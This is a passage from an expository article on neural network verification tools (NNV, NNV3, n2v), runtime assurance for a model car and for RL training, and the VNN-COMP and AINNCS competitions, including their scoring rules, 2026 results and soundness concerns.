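Diego Manzanas Lopez continued working on NNV and led the group's work on neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs). An ordinary layer computes its output directly, while a neural ODE specifies how a value changes over time and outputs the final value. For example, if the rule is z′ = −z and z starts between 1 and 2, z ends between 0.37 and 0.74 after one unit of time. Finding that range is the same kind of problem as predicting which states a physical system can reach, so the group could reuse its older methods for such systems.

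Manzanas Lopez, Choi, Tran and Johnson published NNV 2.0 in 2023. It covered neural ODEs, recurrent networks (which process sequences) and segmentation networks (which label every pixel of an image). Choi was in Tran's group at Nebraska, so Tran's and Johnson's groups were still working on the tool together.

Current students have since taken over much of the work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists Manzanas Lopez first on the NNV team, but he isn't on the 2026 team. Anne Tumlin and Samuel Sasaki led the paper on NNV3, with Manzanas Lopez as a co-author.

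One of NNV3's more useful additions checks how a network behaves when its weights are slightly wrong, for instance because an engineer rounded them to save memory. Tumlin and colleagues allowed errors in one layer about as large as those from rounding to 8 bits. They proved that 69 of 100 images of digits would keep their classification, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

NNV3 also has a mode for networks that are too large for star sets alone. It runs the network on thousands of random inputs and uses the results to build a set that should contain nearly all outputs. With 9,230 samples, the user can be 99.9% confident that the set contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of new inputs drawn in the same way. The team used this to check three properties of an object detector in about two minutes each. Because the set can miss the outputs for rare inputs, which an attacker would look for,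 this isn't verification in the strict sense.

The team also compared NNV3 with the verification library that MathWorks sells for MATLAB. The table shows how many cases each tool proved and how many it disproved by finding a counterexample. NNV3 used its one-star relaxation in every row except the last, where it used a looser one.

| Benchmark | Cases | NNV3: proved, disproved | MathWorks: proved, disproved |
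|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 20 | 10, 3 | 0, 3 |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 | 20 | 9, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Reinforcement-learning controllers | 50 | 32, 14 | 20, 11 |
| OVAL21 image classifiers | 30 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |
| Collins engine-maintenance networks | 62 | 10, 47 | 10, 47 |
| Digit classifier, changes up to 8/255 | 25 | 25, 0 | 25, 0 |

NNV3's apparent win on ACAS Xu was against the MathWorks library's weaker method. The library's better method, which MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* describes as equivalent to DeepPoly, can only check whether a classification stays the same. Properties 3 and 4 aren't of that form, so the library had to use simple ranges. On the digit classifier, the library could use its better method, and both tools proved everything. NNV3 was faster for small changes and slower for large ones, taking 35 seconds against the library's 10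 in the hardest test.

NNV3 can't yet handle attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate parts of its input to one another, so it can't verify today's language models. Tumlin and colleagues have started extending star sets to transformers, but α,β-CROWN and PyRAT are already listed as supporting transformers.

Sasaki, Tumlin, Ben Wooding and Johnson have also built n2v, NNV's Python successor. It adds a gradient-based search for counterexamples and solves linear programs in batches with the free solver HiGHS. StarV is also a Python tool, so there are now two Python versions of NNV's star-set methods, one from Johnson's current students and one from his former student.

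### Runtime checks on a model car

The papers by Patrick Musau and Nathaniel Hamilton discussed next, both from 2022 and co-authored by Johnson, are about runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system while it operates and intervening before it does something dangerous. Neither paper propagates star sets.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) applied real-time reachability to a one-tenth-scale racing car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. They used the simplex architecture, an older design with two controllers and a switch between them. One controller, such as a neural network, drives well but may be unsafe. The other is simple and only has to avoid collisions. The researchers compare this to a driving instructor's car, in which the student drives but the instructor has a second steering wheel and brakes.

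The hard part is deciding when to switch. Using the safe controller all the time would prevent crashes, but the first controller drives better. Musau and colleagues compute every position the car could reach over a short period, given its current state and the first controller's latest command. They do the same for other cars, assuming those cars keep their speed and direction. If the car's reachable positions touch a wall, an obstacle or another car's reachable positions, the safe controller takes over.

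This check avoids the problem NNV has to solve because it doesn't analyze the inside of the network, so it works the same way whether the network has a hundred neurons or a hundred million. But it proves nothing in advance, and its guarantee depends on a good model of the car, on other drivers behaving roughly as the check assumes, and on a safe controller that can still avoid the crash when it takes over.

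The reachability algorithm extends earlier work by Stanley Bak, Johnson and others and represents the reachable sets as boxes. Researchers still cite the conference version of Musau's paper, for example in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), though a citation alone is weak evidence of influence.

### Learning with a safety system switched on

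Hamilton asked how a safety system affects a network that is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A safety system can stop the agent from crashing during training, but the agent may then never learn to avoid crashes on its own.

For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The docking agent started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to arrive at less than 0.2 metres per second. The researchers compared four safety systems, five ways of training, two of them without a safety system, and two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds because luck has a large effect on this kind of training. They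 tested every trained agent 100 times, with the safety system on and off.

The table shows success rates for agents trained with PPO and one of the four safety systems. In half the rows, the agent lost a little reward each time the safety system stepped in.

| Task | Penalty in training | Success with safety system on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
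| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The 2D docking agents had clearly come to depend on the safety system. Penalizing agents for using it reduced this dependence but didn't remove it, and some agents became dependent while others with the same training didn't. Across all the experiments, the most reliable approach was to train without a safety system and penalize the agent for breaking the safety rules. Training this way is fine in a simulator but could be expensive with a real spacecraft. When training has to stay safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a safety system with a penalty for using it. They got the best results from one that intervenes only at the last moment, which they think leaves the agent free to gather more varied experience.

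These tasks are simple, and the docking rewards had been tuned for PPO, so the comparison between the two algorithms is weaker than the other results. A later study, *Learning When to Act* (2026), found a benefit from training with a safety system. Its agents learned both how to control a machine and how long to wait between commands. Agents trained without the safety system and its penalty achieved waiting times that were shorter by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and their control was worse on two of the three tasks. But that study keeps the safety system on after training, so depending on it does no harm, whereas Hamilton's warning applies to agents that will later have to work without one.

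## The competitions and workshops Johnson helped to build

In most comparisons so far, one research group ran its own tool and its rivals' on problems it had chosen. Competitions are a fairer test because the organizers run every tool on the same problems. Johnson has helped to run two from the start: VNN-COMP, for networks on their own, and AINNCS, for networks inside a control loop.

### Who founded what

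The main source for these roles is Johnson's own curriculum vitae. He writes that he co-founded AINNCS, a category of ARCH-COMP, and has chaired it since 2019. He was already in charge of checking that other people could reproduce the results of ARCH-COMP entrants. He also describes himself as a co-founder of VNN-COMP and a co-chair every year since 2020, when he and Changliu Liu, of Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the workshop that went with the first competition. The VNN-COMP reports fit this account. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) wrote up the second competition in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. Johnson also co-authored the 2022, 2025 and 2026 reports, whose lead authors come from ETH Zurich, RWTH Aachen and the Technical University of Munich, which suggests that much of the work has moved to other groups.

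FoMLAS, the Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems, hosted VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2023, but other people set it up. Chih-Hong Cheng and Indranil Saha chaired the first workshop in 2018, and the early committee list on CPS-VO's *FOMLAS 2018* page doesn't include Johnson. Guy Katz and Nina Narodytska chaired the second. Katz's call for papers, *CFP* (2019), lists Johnson as one of 12 members of the programme committee, which reviews submissions. *FoMLAS2023* (Amir, Isac and colleagues, 2023) lists him as one of five presenters of an invited talk on VNN-COMP that year.

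The Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV) took over as host in 2024. Its organizers described it as a continuation of FoMLAS and the WOLVERINE workshop. Johnson does call himself a co-founder of SAIV, and he has been on its steering committee since 2023. Avni, Giacobbe and colleagues' *Preface* (2024), the foreword to the 2024 proceedings, has seven authors, including Johnson, Katz and Narodytska, so he was one of several founders.

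Johnson also co-chaired a 2022 workshop on safe AI for the National Science Foundation, with about 80 participants. He says it led to a research programme of about $20 million, which the foundation launched in 2023.

### How VNN-COMP works

In 2020 each team ran its own tool and reported the results. Since 2021 the organizers have run all the tools on rented Amazon machines. Every network comes as a file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, and every property as a file in the VNN-LIB language. A VNN-LIB file describes what a counterexample would look like. For the ACAS Xu example, it would give the five input ranges and the condition that "no action needed" has the lowest score. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

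An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participating teams vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six benchmarks.

Each team chooses from a few types of machine that cost about the same to rent. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor and 32 virtual processor cores. The other three, including nnenum, ran on one with 64 cores and no graphics processor.

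A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels fifteen correct ones. Answering "unknown", crashing or running out of time scores zero. The organizers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. Suppose the best tool solves 50 instances and earns 500 points. A second tool that solves 40 and gets one wrong has 400 − 150 = 250 points, which gives it a score of 50 instead of the 80 it would have had without the error.

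Rescaling gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. One of the 2026 benchmarks, on safety certificates for control systems, had 12 instances, while another, on classifying sentences, had 1,080. If the best tool solved every instance, each one was worth about 8 points in the final total for the first benchmark and about a tenth of a point for the second.

The scoring rules now put more weight on correctness and less on speed. In 2021 a tool lost 100 points for a wrong answer, got a bonus for being the fastest on an instance, and earned only 1 point for a counterexample that a simple search could find. The organizers later raised the penalty to 150 points, and in 2025 they dropped the speed bonus.

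### A new property language and stricter checks

Johnson was one of 11 authors of a 2025 paper, led by Lucas Cordeiro, that Ladner and colleagues cite on the shortcomings of the first version of VNN-LIB. He didn't create VNN-LIB, for which they cite a 2023 paper by Stefano Demarchi and three co-authors.

That version had no precise syntax and no standard program for reading the files. Each team wrote its own reader, so the tools accepted slightly different files. It also couldn't describe properties that involve two runs of a network, such as monotonicity, which requires that a certain output never go down when one input goes up. A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar, can describe these properties, and comes with readers for several programming languages. All 24 regular benchmarks came in both versions. Four of the six extended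 benchmarks existed only in the new version, including a monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu.

The organizers also changed how they check counterexamples. Computers round numbers, so a tool and the organizers' software can get slightly different outputs from the same input. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. But this changed the problem, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for a "counterexample" just outside the permitted inputs.

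Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organizers compute the output with a fixed version of the same software. Suppose an output of 1.5 or more is unsafe. If the submitted input gives 1.50002, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If it gives 1.49995, which is just below 1.5 but within the remaining tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it gets 10 points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none. Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers, though only in borderline cases like this.

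### The 2026 results

The table shows nine of the 13 tools in the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400. The last column counts wrong answers and counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply.

| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
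| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

Compared with α,β-CROWN, NNV and n2v are much weaker at proving properties than at disproving them. NNV found 81% as many counterexamples but only 52% as many proofs, and the figures for n2v are 88% and 32%. The two tools fall behind on proofs, which mostly need star sets, whereas they search for counterexamples mainly by trying out inputs, which doesn't.

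nnenum's score is low partly because its team lists only 12 of the 24 benchmarks, which capped it at 1,200 points. Its 58 wrong or missing answers also hurt. It proved 51 more properties than n2v and finished with half the score.

### Why bound propagation leads

Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, which proves as much as possible with quick estimates and splits only the remaining cases.

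In the earlier two-input example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) must sum to less than 2.5. Bound propagation uses the same upper lines as the single star and gets the same upper limit on the sum, x₁ + 2. That limit is too loose to prove this, so the method splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂.

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first output is zero and the sum is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which never goes above 2. This case is finished, without splitting the second ReLU.
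- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the sum is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3. The method splits again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The sum is then 2x₁ in one case and x₁ + x₂ in the other, and neither goes above 2.

That makes three finished cases, compared with four for the exact star method. The difference is trivial here, but in a large network each case that finishes early avoids all the splits that would have followed it.

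The estimates also take very little computation. The largest value of 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 is 1.5 + 0.5 + 1, so there is no linear program to solve, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to adjustable slopes, which the program tunes to tighten the bounds. The β refers to multipliers that incorporate the neuron signs fixed by each split. The α,β-CROWN team writes in its entry in Bak and colleagues' report that tuned bounds can be stronger than those of a typical linear-programming verifier, so the slower star sets may not give tighter answers.

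SuperSimple is a helpful comparison. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, built it as a deliberately basic tool, using the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN but no splitting. It proved 544 properties against α,β-CROWN's 1,982, and also fewer than NNV. Bound propagation alone clearly isn't enough to win. (SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.)

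The competition results also can't show how well star sets would do with a good implementation on a graphics processor, because NNV's star-set methods run only on ordinary processors. Some tools use both star sets and bound propagation, including Vibecheck and nnenum, whose team had added some bound propagation by 2025.

### NNV and nnenum since 2021

NNV and nnenum were both among the 12 entrants in 2021. In 2022 nnenum came fourth of 11 and NNV didn't enter, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). In 2025 NNV came fifth of seven and nnenum sixth. The two were close, and they swap places under an alternative scoring scheme in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

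In 2026 NNV again finished fifth, out of 13 tools, while nnenum fell to 11th because five of the six new entrants finished ahead of it. All seven tools from 2025 returned, and among them nnenum was still sixth, while NNV rose from fifth to fourth by overtaking CORA.

The 2022 competition also included a star-set tool from outside Johnson's circle, AVeriNN from Kansas State University. It merges similar neurons to make a smaller network, then analyzes that network with "interval star sets", an extension of ordinary star sets. AVeriNN came last, and its team described it as a proof of concept without the optimizations in NNV and nnenum.

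### Organizers who also compete

Seven of the 13 tools in 2026 came from teams with a member who co-wrote the competition's report: NNV, n2v, nnenum, Vibecheck, CORA, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple. Some of these co-authors also propose benchmarks. For example, Bak co-proposed one on image generators, and Kaulen one on image classifiers that are hard to verify. An organizer could unintentionally favour his own tool by thinking of the problems it handles well as normal.

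There are good replies to this. The benchmarks, results and scoring scripts are public, and in 2026 the organizers also published the software that runs the competition, so anyone with a suitable server can set up a copy. The results also don't look rigged. α,β-CROWN won in 2022, 2025 and 2026, and its 2026 team includes none of the report's authors. Johnson's tools came fifth and eighth.

The vote is harder to defend because, if each tool had one vote in 2026, the votes of the seven tools linked to the organizers would have been enough to put any benchmark into the regular track. This probably made little difference at the top of the ranking, since α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT took the first three places in both tracks, but it could matter more further down.

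### Tuning and unsound answers

Many teams adjust their tools to each benchmark. NNV's team chooses the order of its methods for each one, as did the team behind MN-BaB, the runner-up in 2022. An ordinary user with a new network won't have settings prepared by experts, so the scores may overstate how well the tools would work for that user. The organizers' main safeguard, as described in the 2025 report, is that teams fix their settings before the final test sets become public. This stops teams from tuning to particular images, but they can still tune to the networks, many of which return each year.

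Two entries suggest how much tuning matters. NeuralSAT, which its team says needs no tuning, came fourth. Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to show what someone without expert knowledge could achieve, and it solved 46% of the regular instances. Expertise presumably helps with the rest. Ladner and colleagues list reducing tuning among their aims for future competitions.

Unsound answers are the more serious problem, because a false proof is penalized only if another tool exposes it. A success earns 10 points and an error loses 150, so a tool that claims a proof it does not have gains points on average whenever the risk of exposure is below one in sixteen.

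SobolBox, which came 12th, samples many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports the property as proved if none of them is unsafe. Its author openly calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them, and the organizers marked no more than two wrong. NNV and n2v also have a probabilistic mode for large networks, and the published totals don't separate its answers from real proofs. Some of the "proved" properties in the table may therefore be only very likely to hold.

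The penalties may also be weaker than they look. Agate, a new tool, had 254 correct proofs and 955 wrong or missing answers, many caused by a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Its final score was 0, although 955 penalties should have put it far below zero, so the scoring apparently has a floor. If the floor applies to each benchmark separately, a tool that fails badly on one benchmark loses only its points there. That might be how NeuralSAT came fourth with 94 wrong or missing answers.

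The organizers plan more rigorous soundness tests and want to use known answers where a benchmark has them. In the longer term, they hope to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would settle whether the answers it covers are correct.

### AINNCS

AINNCS tests whether a whole system stays safe while a network controls it. Johnson's group leads the latest report, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The four tools that attempted its 12 problems were CORA, JuliaReach, immrax and CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to control loops. NNV took part in earlier years but isn't among the four.

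One of the problems tests whether an aircraft stays safe while its pilot follows advice from a set of networks related to ACAS Xu, which a proof about an isolated ACAS Xu network does not show. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is descending, and the networks advise the pilot once a second. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft for ten seconds. If the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove that it does for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and all find a violation at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second.

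The organizers aim to show the range of existing solutions, so they don't rank the tools. The results also aren't always comparable. The official problems have the network issue a command at fixed intervals, but immrax treats it as reacting continuously. On a pendulum problem, the other three tools prove the controller safe, while immrax, using its continuous model, finds that it fails.

The table gives some of the times for successful proofs.

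| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor holding its height | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | Unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
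| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

Bound propagation doesn't dominate here as it does in VNN-COMP. CORA, which uses a curved variant of the zonotope, was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, though it was slower or got no answer on some other problems. How a controller is trained can matter more than the choice of tool. CORA verified the robustly trained robot controller about 180 times faster than the ordinary one, which supports Johnson's advice to design networks for verification from the start.

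Progress is slow. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons, and the 2026 problems were the same as in 2025, with participants solving nearly the same ones. The docking problem remains open because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. AINNCS also has no counterpart to VNN-LIB, and participants still get the properties as a plain text file. Sasaki and colleagues think a standard format would make it easier for new tools to join.
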